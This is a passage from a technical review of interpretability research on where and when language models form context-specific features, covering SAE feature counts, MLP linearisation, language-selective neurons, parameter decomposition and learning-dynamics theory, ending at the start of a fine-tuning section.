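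Liu and Deng count a feature as token-related if its ten highest-scoring tokens have similar spellings and embeddings and a few tokens dominate its scores. For example, the top tokens of one feature in layer 27 of Gemma 2 9B include "perfect", "perfection" and "flawless". The cutoffs come from the median values in one reference layer, so the exact percentages matter less than how they change with depth.

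An average of 24.01% of features per layer were token-related in Gemma 2 2B, and 25.62% in Gemma 2 9B, according to the output-token calculation. The share was high in the first layers, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. The input-token calculation gave a similar U-shape, as expected, because Gemma uses the same vectors for embeddings and unembeddings, and the encoder and decoder vectors of its SAE features are closely aligned.

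Llama 3.1 8B has separate embeddings and unembeddings. Its features that match input tokens were very common in the first layers and almost absent after the first third of the network. Features that match output tokens were almost absent at the start but made up more than half of the final layer. The early peak in Gemma may therefore also consist of features that match input tokens, which the output-token calculation includes only because Gemma uses the same vectors for embedding and unembedding.

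To test the output-token classification, Liu and Deng set individual features to zero on the text that activated them most. They paired each token-related feature with one that was not token-related but was active at the same position and had a decoder vector of equal length. They tested 16 sets of up to 100 pairs from Gemma 2 9B and Llama. Removing the token-related feature changed the associated token's score more than removing the other feature in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the set. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1 for token-related features and between 0.02 and 0.13 for the others.

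The features' influence on attention peaked in the middle layers. In Gemma, the average attention score between features was negative in the early and late layers and strongly positive in between. Llama's scores were negative in almost every layer but were also largest in magnitude around the middle. The sign matters little, because adding the same number to all of a token's attention scores leaves its attention weights unchanged.

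Liu and Deng also looked for features that direct at least 95% of a head's attention to just ten other features. They found such features at every depth, not only in the middle layers. Removing one of them changed the relevant head's attention pattern by a median of 43 to 2,161 times as much as removing a comparable feature did. For features that attract attention, the median was 9 to 37 times as much.

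Neither count measures context specificity directly. The feature for "the" in mathematical prose promotes "denominator" and "theorem", whose spellings have little in common, so it might not count as token-related. The dip in the middle of Gemma is consistent with features like this but doesn't show that they are there. The counts also include features that a layer passed on, so a layer with many token-related features may not have created them.

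### Where MLPs need their nonlinear function

Another approach is to look for layers that could combine items with contexts. If a linear map can replace an MLP without making the model's predictions worse, that MLP is probably not combining items with contexts in a way the model needs. Balogh (2026), in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, fitted the best linear map to each MLP and measured how much the replacement raised perplexity, the exponential of the loss. The table gives the smallest and largest increases among the layers tested in each model, with layers numbered from 0.

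| Model | Number of layers | Cheapest replacement | Most expensive replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 24 | Layer 8: 1.6% | Layer 23: 12.3% |
| GPT-2 Large | 36 | Layer 5: 0.38% | Layer 31: 3.7% |
| Pythia-160M | 12 | Layer 5: 8.6% | Layer 2: 117.9% |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | Layer 12: 3.1% | Layer 6: 28.6% |
| Pythia-1B | 16 | Layer 6: 7.4% | Layer 2: 31.7% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 32 | Layer 10: 1.9% | Layer 0: 513.2% |

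In Pythia-2.8B, replacing any one of layers 7 to 15 degrades performance by less than 4%, while replacing one of the first or last few layers degrades it more. Balogh interprets this as a general pattern in which the outer layers do the most nonlinear work. But in GPT-2 Large, no layer's replacement degrades performance much, and in Pythia-410M, the tested layer whose replacement does the most damage is a quarter of the way through the network.

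The largest figure in the table does not reflect context. Pythia computes attention and the MLP in parallel, so the MLP reads the residual stream before attention in the same layer has added to it. In layer 0, the MLP therefore receives only the current token's embedding, which it can transform nonlinearly but cannot combine with information from other tokens.

Averages over all text can also hide the computations that matter here. At layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, the linear map raised the loss by only 0.003 at the median position, but by 0.45 or more at the worst 5%. An MLP that computes many rare combinations could therefore look almost linear on average.

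Balogh then asked what distinguishes the positions where the nonlinear function matters. Simple classifiers predicted whether the linear map would do relatively well or badly at each position, using either the whole MLP input, the token's embedding alone, or the MLP input minus that embedding, which Balogh calls the context. The scores are AUC values, the probability that a classifier ranks a random position of one kind above a random position of the other, so guessing gives 0.5.

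| Layer of GPT-2 Medium | Whole input | Token alone | Context alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.536 | 0.533 | 0.538 |
| 12 | 0.579 | 0.568 | 0.575 |
| 23 | 0.609 | 0.567 | 0.605 |

In layer 23, the context alone predicts almost as well as the whole input, but both predictions are weak. In earlier layers, the difference between token and context is negligible. The context part also contains everything earlier MLPs computed from the token, so it is not independent of the token.

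A more direct test supports Balogh's conclusion that the token does not determine whether the nonlinear function matters. Balogh listed 221 tokens for which the function seemed important at layer 12, then checked them in other Wikipedia articles. Of the 149 that occurred often enough to check, only 47 still met the criterion. The correlation between a token's values in the two samples was 0.04, and for fiction it was −0.06. We would expect this if the function responds to a token and its context together. Noise could also contribute, because a token needed only ten occurrences to be listed.

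Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of MLPs on context in another way in an earlier paper, *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*. They calculated how much each token in a text contributes to another token's vector before and after the MLP. An MLP can change these contributions by strengthening or weakening what attention has brought in from other positions. They divided the output of the nonlinear function among the tokens by gradually increasing the inputs from zero and adding up each input's effect along the way.

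In GPT-2, the MLPs in the shallow layers changed these contributions most. In BERT, an older model that fills in missing words using the text on both sides, the largest changes were in layer 3 and layers 9 to 11. The MLPs often strengthened links between pieces of one word, such as "begin" and "ning", or between words in a fixed expression, such as "soap" and "opera". This agrees with Gurnee and colleagues' finding that neurons in early layers detect compound terms like "social security". But the residual connection and normalisation around each MLP partly cancelled the changes, so a large change inside an MLP does not always produce a large change in the stream.

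### Neurons for languages and rare tokens

The language of a text is one of the broadest contexts a model can represent, and several studies have located neurons that respond to it. Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detachable*, studied Spanish, Chinese, English and computer code in three instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. For each neuron they calculated

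share = average activation on one kind of text / sum of its averages on all four kinds

The calculation ignores the sign of the activations. A neuron with no preference has a share of 0.25 for each kind of text. In each model, between 0.65% and 1.14% of the neurons had a share above 0.60 for one kind of text.

For each kind of text, the researchers set the 2% of neurons most selective for it to zero and compared the result with removing the same number of random neurons. The loss on that text rose by an extra 1.82 to 3.37 on average, depending on the model, while the average effect on the other kinds was close to zero. An increase of 1 means that the model typically gives the correct token about 2.7 times less probability. The largest effect was for Chinese in Mistral-7B, where the loss rose by an extra 8.58 on Chinese and 0.013 on English.

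The Spanish and Chinese neurons were concentrated in the final layers, while the English and code neurons were spread fairly evenly. In contrast, a 2024 study by Tang and colleagues found language-specific neurons at both ends of the network in models without instruction tuning. A common explanation for that pattern is that a model converts other languages into a representation close to English in its first layers and back into the original language in its last ones. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning merges the input half of this process into the shared representation. They acknowledge that the comparison is indirect because the two studies used different models and training methods. Applying one method to the same model before and after instruction tuning would be a better test.

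The neurons in these studies may also have different functions. Gurnee and colleagues found their French and Go neurons in middle layers, and Quirke and colleagues' German neuron affected the output partly through later neurons. A neuron in the final layer can hardly affect the output this way, so a Chinese neuron there probably promotes Chinese tokens directly. Both kinds would count as language-selective, but only the middle-layer neuron is well placed to turn a general feature into a context-specific one.

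A neuron's selective activity is also weak evidence of what else it does. Armstrong and colleagues found that removing the code neurons lowered accuracy on grade-school maths problems by 16 to 24 percentage points more than removing random neurons did, even though the problems are written in English.

The researchers repeated the analysis for four academic areas, including biomedicine and the humanities. None of the 939,008 neurons in the three models had a share above 0.60, but a linear probe could identify the area from the activations more than 85% of the time. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that models form separate groups of neurons only for text types that use different tokens, such as Chinese and English, and not for fields like biology and physics, whose tokens are mostly the same.

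This does not rule out features for academic subjects. A probe could detect a direction spread over many shared neurons, even though no single neuron would be selective for it. Removing the neurons with the strongest preference for an area also reduced accuracy more in that area than in the others, by 0.12 to 0.18 compared with 0.03 to 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Rare tokens raise a similar question, since many technical terms occur mainly in one kind of text. In *Distributed Specialization*, Liu, Wang and Li (2025) investigated whether GPT-2 and Pythia models process rare tokens in a separate module. They fixed each neuron in the last MLP at its average activation and measured how much the loss on rare tokens changed. About 1% of the neurons had a much larger effect than the trend among the others would predict. They found no such group for common tokens.

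These neurons tend to vary together. Describing 95% of the variation in their activations took 72% to 81% as many dimensions as there were neurons, compared with 82% to 90% for random groups of the same size. But the neurons did not form distinct clusters. The conference version of *Distributed Specialization* gives clustering scores of 0.05 to 0.11 for them and 0.04 to 0.09 for random groups. It also reports that removing a single attention head had an effect of 7% to 8%, compared with 42% to 45% for a whole layer, so rare tokens do not seem to depend on one dedicated head.

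The study therefore supports the idea that neurons can specialise within a layer without forming a separate module. The researchers looked for rare-token neurons only in the last layer, so the study does not show that this specialisation arises there rather than in earlier layers.

### Splitting the weights themselves

Parameter decomposition divides a model's weight matrices into parts, only a few of which should be necessary on any given input. The first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), needed a lot of computation because each part was as large as the whole network. Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) used much simpler parts. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) introduced adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) and applied it to a whole language model, though one with only four layers and 67 million parameters.

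VPD writes each weight matrix W as

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each part reads the input along one direction, v, and writes its output along another, u. Δ is a small remainder that makes the sum exact. A second network estimates how important each part is at each token, from 0 for unnecessary to 1 for essential. Training then scales down the parts rated unimportant, in many combinations, and requires the model's output to stay nearly the same. Some of these combinations are chosen to change the output as much as possible.

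This requirement makes the method less likely to produce context-specific parts that the model doesn't have. Suppose the model has one mechanism that writes a vector of length 1 whenever green is present. A decomposition could replace it with one part for green in code and another for green in prose, each writing the same vector at full strength. The output would be correct if only the relevant part were active. But VPD may also leave on the part labeled unimportant, and the output would then have a length of 2 instead of 1.

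When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available parts by a factor of eight, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while the number of active transcoder features grew roughly in proportion to dictionary size. A context-specific part found by VPD is therefore better evidence of a specific mechanism in the model than an SAE feature with a similar label.

Closing brackets provide the clearest example of a general mechanism that can be separated from a specific one. After the text "< u , v", the model gives ">" a probability of 0.547. Removing two parts from the MLPs in layers 2 and 3 lowered this to 0.046 and raised the probability of other marks, such as ")". The model could still predict that a bracket or similar mark would close, but it had largely lost the information that it should be an angle bracket.

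Layer 1 seems to supply the general information that something is open, and layer 2 the information about which bracket it is. Removing the relevant output parts of layer 2's attention lowered the probability of ">" to 0.02 and raised that of ")" from 0.079 to 0.279. Removing those of layer 1 lowered the probability of ">" to 0.015, but made the end of the text the most likely prediction, rather than another bracket. The two layers' roles are not fully separate, because layer 1 also has parts that respond mainly to angle brackets, alongside others that respond to opening brackets in general.

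Pronouns are another example. The model predicts "her" after "The princess lost" and "his" after "The prince lost". In the princess sentence, one route through attention in layer 3 carries gender information from "princess" to "lost", and removing the route's output part made "his" the most likely word. The corresponding parts for "prince" were less specific to gender. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that "his" is the default and that the model has a specific mechanism for overriding it.

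Two other findings, unlike these examples, involve the same item in two contexts. Six parts of the MLP in layer 2 respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as a colon, but hardly at all to the same character elsewhere. Another part of that MLP is strongly active on the verb "like" in "I'd like to do something like this", but only weakly active on the second "like", where it doesn't matter for the output. The researchers did not identify a general mechanism for colons or for "like" to compare these parts with.

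Attention can also make a part specific to a context. One query part in layer 1 responds to linking verbs such as "is" and "seems", but it usually affects the output only when "it", "there" or a similar word comes earlier. It works with two key parts. One responds to "it", and the other responds mainly to "there" but also to "here" and "it". Their functions overlap, so the model is not neatly divided into one general mechanism and separate specific ones. Most query and key parts in this layer also span several attention heads, so a study of individual heads could miss them or count one mechanism several times.

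The decomposition is still imperfect. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the parts with nonzero importance, the loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. A longer search for harmful combinations also found sets of supposedly unimportant parts whose removal completely changed the output, so some of those parts matter more than the method estimates.

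### Why the locations differ

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a location. Suppose that green and code are both present at a token from layer 3, and the MLP in layer 6 combines them into a separate feature. Attention in layer 14 copies this feature to the next token, where layer 20 uses it to promote the digits of a hex code. Each method would then identify different layers:

| Method | Layers it would identify |
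|---|---|
| Linear probe for green in code | From layer 3, since a probe with a threshold can combine the two general features itself |
| Interaction in each MLP's output | Layer 6 |
| Removing the feature from the first token | Between layers 6 and 14, before attention has copied it |
| Comparing features with output tokens | Layer 20 |

All four results would be correct. The probe shows where the information is available, and the interaction shows where the model combines it. Removal shows where the rest of the computation depends on the feature, which may be many layers after the model formed it.

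In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) applied SPD to GPT-2 Small using only two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant playing basketball and one about Tiger Woods playing golf. They found two parts of the first MLP that were active only on Bryant's name and one that was active only on "Woods". Removing the parts for one athlete made the model much less likely to name that athlete's sport but had little effect on the other sentence.

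Christensen and Smith suggest that the first MLP may be where the model stores these facts, whereas earlier researchers placed them nearer the middle of the network. But the first MLP could instead help the model recognise the name, with a later layer supplying the sport. In either case, removing the early parts would stop the model from answering correctly. The model could still name Tiger Woods when asked for the most famous golfer, but that question doesn't contain his name, so the result doesn't show which explanation is right. Christensen and Smith also cite a study that found researchers can edit a fact in a layer that doesn't store it.

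A small set of parts can also produce the right answer without accounting for the whole computation. For the princess sentence, Bushnaq and colleagues found six parts that were enough to give "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than the original model's 0.586. But when they also switched on harmful combinations of the other parts, the probability fell below 0.0005. The six parts promoted "her" but did not suppress the other words that the rest of the model could promote. A set of 150 parts, spread over many positions and layers, remained fairly accurate under the same test.

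## How training makes weights specialise

A model's weights start as random numbers, and training adjusts them in many small steps to reduce the loss. This procedure doesn't explicitly favour general features over specific ones, but mathematical studies of simpler networks predict that broad distinctions usually form before narrow ones, and that weights shared by many contexts learn faster than weights used in only one. Language models only partly fit these predictions.

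### Broad distinctions in linear networks

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, worked out the whole course of learning for a network that multiplies its input by two matrices in turn:

ŷ = W₂W₁x

The input x identifies an item, such as a canary, and the output ŷ predicts its properties, such as whether it can fly. Without a nonlinear function between them, two matrices can compute no more than one. But they learn differently from a single matrix, because the update to each is proportional to the other. Learning is therefore slow while both are small and speeds up as they grow.

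The outcome depends on which properties go with which items in the training data. Singular value decomposition splits the matrix of these correlations into separate patterns, or modes:

correlations = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

In each mode, v contrasts some items with others, u gives the properties that go with the contrast, and the singular value s measures how strong the pattern is in the data.

The table below adapts an example from the paper. The values 1 and −1 stand for opposite properties, and 0 means that neither applies.

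| | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves or stays put | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Eats or makes its own food | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Flies or swims | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has bark or petals | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The contrast between animals and plants fills eight cells, while each of the two narrower contrasts fills two. The three contrasts are perpendicular, so the singular value of each is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. This is √8 for the contrast between animals and plants, twice the √2 for each narrower contrast.

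During training, the strength a of each mode in the network rises along an S-shaped curve from a small starting value a₀ to s:

a(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

Here t is time, and τ is a constant that depends on the learning rate. A mode that starts at a small strength ε comes within ε of its final value after about

t = (τ/s) ln(s/ε)

Learning time is inversely proportional to the singular value, apart from the logarithmic factor. If we scale the two singular values to 2 and 1 and set τ to 1 and ε to 0.001, the network learns the broad contrast in 3.8 units of time and a narrow one in 6.9. The next table shows how much of each contrast the network has learned over time. The last column is for a network with a single matrix, in which the singular value has almost no effect on the timing.

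| Time | Broad contrast | Narrow contrast | Either contrast, single matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 1% | 63% |
| 2 | 60% | 5% | 86% |
| 3 | 99% | 29% | 95% |
| 4 | 100% | 75% | 98% |
| 5 | 100% | 96% | 99% |

At time 3, the two-matrix network has learned that canaries and salmon are both animals but hardly distinguishes them. This can produce temporary errors. In the original example, the network partly predicts that salmon can fly, then unlearns this as it learns to distinguish birds from fish. By analogy, a language model might at first predict the same words after "green" in code as in prose.

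However, the theorem is about singular values, and a broad distinction does not always have a larger one than a narrow distinction. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli showed that it does when items inherit their properties down a family tree with occasional random changes. They also constructed data in which the narrowest categories differ so sharply that the distinctions between them have larger singular values than the broad ones. If canaries and salmon in the table above differed in five properties instead of one, their contrast would have a singular value of √10, and the network would learn it before the difference between animals and plants.

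Some patterns are too weak for the network to learn at all. Suppose a category consists of K items that share L properties, hidden in noisy data with N items and R properties. The network learns the category only if

signal-to-noise ratio × KL / √(NR) > 1

At a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, the network can learn a category of 40 items and 40 properties among 1,000 items and 1,600 properties, which scores 1.26. It cannot learn a category with 30 of each, which scores 0.71. A context-specific pattern therefore needs enough similar examples for the network to learn it.

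These results require small initial weights, a small learning rate and nearly uncorrelated inputs. In the theory, every item also has its own input. But a transformer has to build "green in code" from separate information about green and code, and no linear network can compute that combination.

### Shared pathways in gated networks

In *The Neural Race Reduction*, Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022) extended the theory with gates, which switch parts of an otherwise linear network on or off for each input. The researchers set the gates in advance, and training changed only the weights. A ReLU neuron is similar to a gated linear neuron, except that its own input determines whether it is on.

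Each pathway through such a network learns as a linear network would, from the examples for which its gates are open. As before, a larger singular value makes a pathway learn faster. A weight matrix also learns faster if more pathways pass through it, because it receives updates from all of them.

The researchers demonstrated the second effect with a network that has M sources of input and M kinds of output, and therefore M² possible routes. Let B₁ be the strength of one mode in the input and output weights, and B₂ its strength in the hidden weights between them. If P routes share each hidden pathway, then

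τ dB₁/dt = (√P/M²) B₂B₁ × error

τ dB₂/dt = (P/M²) B₁² × error

With 10 sources and 10 kinds of output, there are 100 routes. If each has its own pathway, P is 1 and both factors are 0.01. If all share one pathway, P is 100 and the factors are 0.1 and 1. At the same strengths and error, the shared hidden weights therefore change 100 times as fast as the separate ones. When a network contains both kinds of pathway, the shared one reduces most of the error before the separate ones have grown much.

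Sharing also lets the network handle routes it wasn't trained on. In experiments with handwritten digits and small photographs, the researchers rotated or rearranged the inputs and outputs to create up to 10,000 routes. Once training covered about 40% of them, accuracy on the others was almost as good as on the training routes. This worked only with small initial weights. Networks with large initial weights learned the training routes equally well but failed on the rest, because they kept a different random representation for each source.

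By analogy, a pathway for green in every context should develop faster than one for green in code alone, because every text about something green updates it. But a shared pathway was enough in this experiment because the correct mapping was the same for every route, whereas the next characters after "green" depend on whether the text is code.

### ReLU networks without context-specific neurons

In *Make Haste Slowly*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025) trained a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons on a context-dependent task and let it learn its own gates. Each input specifies an item and one of three contexts. Some of the item's properties are the same in every context, while others apply in only one.

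With three contexts, the network formed one group of neurons for the common properties, which was active on every example and learned the average output. The other neurons formed three groups, each active in two of the three contexts. With four or five contexts, each such group was active in all but one. No neuron was specific to a single context, although one might expect the network to form a separate group for each.

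Such neurons can still produce a context-specific output. Suppose one neuron's activation is 1 in every context, and another's is 1 except in code, where it is 0. Subtracting the second from the first gives 1 in code and 0 everywhere else.

Jarvis and colleagues attribute the pattern to learning speed, because a neuron that is active in more contexts receives more updates. They first prove that a single hidden layer limits which gates are useful. A neuron cannot be active for item 1 in context 1 and for item 2 in context 2 but inactive when the items are swapped. It must switch on according to the context or respond to just one example. They then argue that only one pattern of gates matches the network's loss curve, and that this pattern also learns fastest. They rule out most alternatives mathematically, but choose between groups active in one context and groups active in two by simulating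 both.

A second hidden layer lets neurons combine items with contexts more freely, but the network still used one common group and groups active in two contexts. In these deeper networks, the common group formed around epoch 500 (an epoch is one pass through the data) and the contextual groups only around epoch 12,000, though the timing varied over 100 runs. This is a clear example of general weights forming long before specialised ones, but the network had no attention and was trained on squared error with every item in every context.

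Pythia has neurons for French, German and Go code, so the toy task's lack of context-specific neurons does not carry over to language models. The toy task has a few equally common contexts that share all their items. French, by contrast, is a small part of Pythia's training text and has its own vocabulary, so a neuron active everywhere except in French would be of little use.

### Two tests in small transformers

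*Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) tests the linear theory's prediction more directly by analysing the matrix of scores that a model gives each possible next token after each text. In a simplified model of training, the singular values that end up largest also start growing first. A two-layer transformer trained on natural language learned in the corresponding order, separating broad categories such as animals and plants before making finer distinctions. However, this experiment compared broad categories with narrower ones, rather than the same item in different contexts.

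A second study, *Structure Before Collapse* (2026), is closer to that case. It includes a simple model with eight classes, each a combination of one of two colours and one of four shapes. The network has to give every combination its own label, so the labels don't indicate that two classes share a colour. Early in training, combinations that shared a colour or shape nevertheless had similar vectors. Later these vectors became less similar, and all eight classes moved towards being equally far apart. Transformers went through the same two stages.

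This resembles a change from a compositional code to a local one. If the vectors went from pure sums to equal distances, the interaction share would rise from zero to (2 − 1)(4 − 1)/(8 − 1) = 3/7, or about 43%. The first stage also appeared when the researchers fixed the output weights in the final, equidistant arrangement, so it does not depend on the output weights learning about colours and shapes. But the simple model receives colour and shape as ready-made inputs, and its labels strongly favour separating the combinations, whereas most words in ordinary text are compatible with both kinds of code.

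### What the first steps write into attention

Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, derived the earliest weights of an attention-only transformer from statistics of its training text. They began with very small weights and kept only the largest term of each update. Three kinds of statistics then determine all the weights:

- The bigram mapping B records how often one token directly follows another. For tokens i and j and a vocabulary of N tokens, B[i, j] = P(i) P(j | i) − P(i)/N.
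- The interchangeability mapping BᵀB is high for frequent tokens that tend to follow the same words, such as "happy" and "sad".
- The context mapping Φ records which tokens tend to appear anywhere earlier in the text. In children's stories, "pond" and "lake" often come before "fish".

After s training steps with learning rate η, the weights in every layer are approximately

output weights ≈ sη B

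value weights ≈ ½ s(s − 1) η² ΦᵀBᵀ

attention weights ≈ k(s) η⁴ Q

The attention weights determine which tokens a head attends to, and the value weights determine what it copies from them. Q combines all three mappings and measures how well one token predicts what follows another. The factor k(s) eventually grows like s⁴/8. The output weights therefore grow first, followed by the value weights and then the attention weights.

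The order matters for context-specific features. While the attention weights are close to zero, each head spreads its attention almost evenly over the earlier tokens. The score for the next word is then nearly a sum of two parts, one from the current token and one from the average of the tokens before it, so the model starts with something like a compositional code. It can combine "green" and "code" into more than this sum only after attention has become selective or, in a full transformer, with the help of its MLPs.

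Im and colleagues tested the formulas on a three-layer model with a vocabulary of 3,000 words, trained on 200-token sequences from simple children's stories. At a learning rate of 0.005, all the weights had a cosine similarity of at least 0.998 to the predicted weights over 100 epochs. At ten times that rate, the similarity was at least 0.9 after 30 epochs and still above 0.7 after 100, by which point the loss had fallen from 8.00 to 5.35.

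The match lasts much longer than the theorem guarantees. For L layers and sequences of length T, the guarantee holds for at most

s = (1/η) × min(5/(8√T), 1/(12L))

steps. For this model, that is five steps at the lower learning rate and less than one at the higher rate, compared with about 3,200 steps in the experiment.

The researchers also removed the predicted component from one trained matrix at a time. The loss rose from 5.349 to 8.287 for the output weights and to between 6.19 and 6.53 for the value weights, but to at most 5.361 for the attention weights. The attention weights select context, and the formula predicts their direction well, but removing that direction hardly affected the model's predictions at this stage.

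In Pythia-1.4B, which does have MLPs, similarities between tokens early in training closely matched the predicted ones in almost every layer. They later drifted away from the predictions, starting in the earlier layers. The researchers examined heads separately in three layers, and those in the middle of the three became different from one another fastest. The researchers gave the model each token on its own, so the comparison shows how general associations between tokens form and fade, but cannot detect a feature that needs context.

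### Features with no immediate use

The loss at each position depends on the next token, but many context-specific features do not help to predict it. In a style sheet that contains "green: #00FF00", the token after "green" would be a colon whatever the colour, so the feature for green in code helps only later, when the model predicts the digits.

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, identify three ways in which training can still produce such a feature. Let Lⱼ be the loss for the prediction at position j, and ∇Lⱼ its gradient, which determines the weight update. Let ∇Lⱼ* be the same gradient with all paths through the residual stream at position i of a chosen layer blocked. The total gradient is then the sum of three parts:

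direct = ∇Lᵢ − ∇Lᵢ*

pre-cached = Σ (∇Lⱼ − ∇Lⱼ*), over all positions j other than i

shared = Σ ∇Lⱼ*, over all positions j

The direct part improves the prediction of the next token. The pre-cached part improves predictions at later positions, where attention heads can read the vector at position i. The shared part arises because a transformer uses the same weights at every position, so the weights that compute a useful feature at one position may also activate it at other positions where it isn't useful.

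The shared part may explain why general features are easy to learn. If training on prose builds a detector for green, the detector will also respond to green in code unless another weight stops it. To make the feature specific, training has to add a dependence on context, and that dependence has to reduce the loss somewhere.

To measure the three parts, Rofin and colleagues trained a model twice with the same random seed and data order. The first run gave them the final feature. During the second, they calculated how far each part of each update moved the model towards that feature. They applied this to a small transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. The model represents both squares that affect which moves are legal next and squares that do not. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for each part's total influence on these representations.

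| Part of the gradient | Squares that affect the next move | Other squares |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

For the other squares, the direct influence could be zero, and most of the influence comes from shared weights. The model also represents these squares less accurately, as expected if training does less to make it learn them.

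For language, the researchers trained small models on children's stories, with and without the pre-cached part. Without it, the loss was 3.29 instead of 2.53. Features for parts of speech and grammatical relations were almost unaffected, but at least one other feature, a token's position in the original story, did depend on the pre-cached part.

Retraining a large model twice would be too expensive, so researchers instead removed individual SAE features from Gemma 2 2B and divided the change in later predictions by the change in the next one. Features related to code and other formal text had unusually high or low ratios more often than the rest. Strengthening the features with high ratios also made the model write more code. This suggests that many code features help predict later tokens, although the ratio describes the finished model, not how training produced the features. Nobody has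 compared a general feature with its context-specific version in this way.

### Following features through pretraining

A crosscoder trained on saved copies of a model, instead of on different layers, can track features over time. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, used 32 snapshots each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, from the random starting weights to step 143,000, and recorded activations from one middle layer. The length of a feature's decoder vector for a snapshot indicates how strongly the feature is present in that snapshot.

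Some features already existed in the randomly initialised network. They responded mainly to particular tokens and faded during training. Most others began to form around step 1,000. By then the models' predictions nearly matched the frequencies of single tokens and token pairs, which agrees with the early role of bigrams in Im and colleagues' theory. Around the same step, the features' directions changed until they were almost perpendicular to the old ones. The directions then rotated slowly, and most features persisted through more than 60% of the snapshots.

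*Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) also finds that most features that appear or disappear do so early, in the first 10,000 steps (about 7% of training). It matches features from separate SAEs at seven checkpoints of two Pythia models.

More complex features tended to form later, though the relationship was weak. A language model rated the complexity of 100 features, and the ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with the time when each feature was strongest, so complexity accounts for about a tenth of the variation in timing. In Pythia-6.9B, features that respond to the previous token mostly appeared between training steps 1,000 and 5,000. Features that recognise a repeated sequence, and others that Ge and colleagues class as context-sensitive, mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

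This order fits the idea that context-specific features come later, but the groups contain different features rather than general and specific versions of the same one. One pair in Pythia-160M comes close. Both features responded to plural nouns, and one was specialised for plural subjects. Both were among the earliest of the features that mattered for choosing the right verb form, so they do not clearly show whether the general or the specific feature comes first.

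Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, report what looks like the opposite order. They compared checkpoints of three models with about a billion parameters each and estimated how much each feature contributed to subject-verb agreement at each checkpoint. The table shows how the influence of four features in Pythia-1B was divided among three checkpoints. Each row adds up to 1, apart from rounding.

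| Feature | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion tokens | 286 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "-ans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The singular noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The model begins with features for particular tokens and later relies more on features for whole grammatical classes. Bayazit and colleagues describe this as a progression towards abstraction. They labelled the features by hand, examined only one middle layer and selected features for a single kind of grammatical task, so the pattern may not hold for other features.

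### Does the general feature come first?

The two crosscoder studies partly disagree because "general" can mean two things. A feature can cover many items, as the one for prepositions does, or it can cover one item in many contexts. The feature for "-ans" covers only one word piece, but it is general in the second sense because it responds to that piece in any kind of text. A model could learn a feature for "green" first, then a broader one for colours and a narrower one for green in code, which would be compatible with both crosscoder results.

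The results for different languages are harder to fit to a simple rule. Language is a context, and in the multilingual model BLOOM-1B, the overall trend runs from context-specific features to general ones. Bayazit and colleagues found a feature for main verbs that was active only in English and had most of its influence at the earliest checkpoint. Features that covered several languages became more common later, especially for languages in the Latin script. However, some multilingual features, including one for relative pronouns, were already important at the first checkpoint, and the overlap between languages dipped slightly before it rose.

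The neural race offers a possible explanation. In Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen's experiments, shared pathways won reliably only if training covered about 40% of the routes from inputs to outputs. French text mostly continues in French and Arabic text in Arabic, so multilingual training covers few routes from one language to another, and a shared pathway should have only a weak advantage at first. By contrast, a colour token such as "green" has the same embedding in prose and in code, which gives the model a common starting point that translations of a word lack.

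The German circuit is still the best-documented case of a general mechanism that later became context-specific. Its n-gram detectors worked without the German neuron before they came to depend on it. A crosscoder could easily misrepresent such a change because it gives each feature one activation for all snapshots. A feature that responded to green everywhere at step 2,000 and only in code at step 50,000 would appear as two features, one fading and one growing. This would look like one feature replacing another, when the model had gradually narrowed an existing feature.

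The theory's quantitative predictions remain largely untested for the same word in different kinds of text. Researchers could estimate from the training text how strongly green differs from other colours in general, and how strongly green in code differs from green in prose. If the linear theory carries over, the ratio between those strengths should roughly predict the ratio between their learning times. Using Pythia's public checkpoints, researchers could measure the item, context and interaction parts of the activations throughout training and compare their growth with the prediction, without relying on a dictionary. Nobody appears to have done this.

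## What fine-tuning changes in features and weights

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. It is the cleanest setting for studying how weights specialise, because researchers have the weights from before and after and can compute the difference exactly:

ΔW = W_after − W_before

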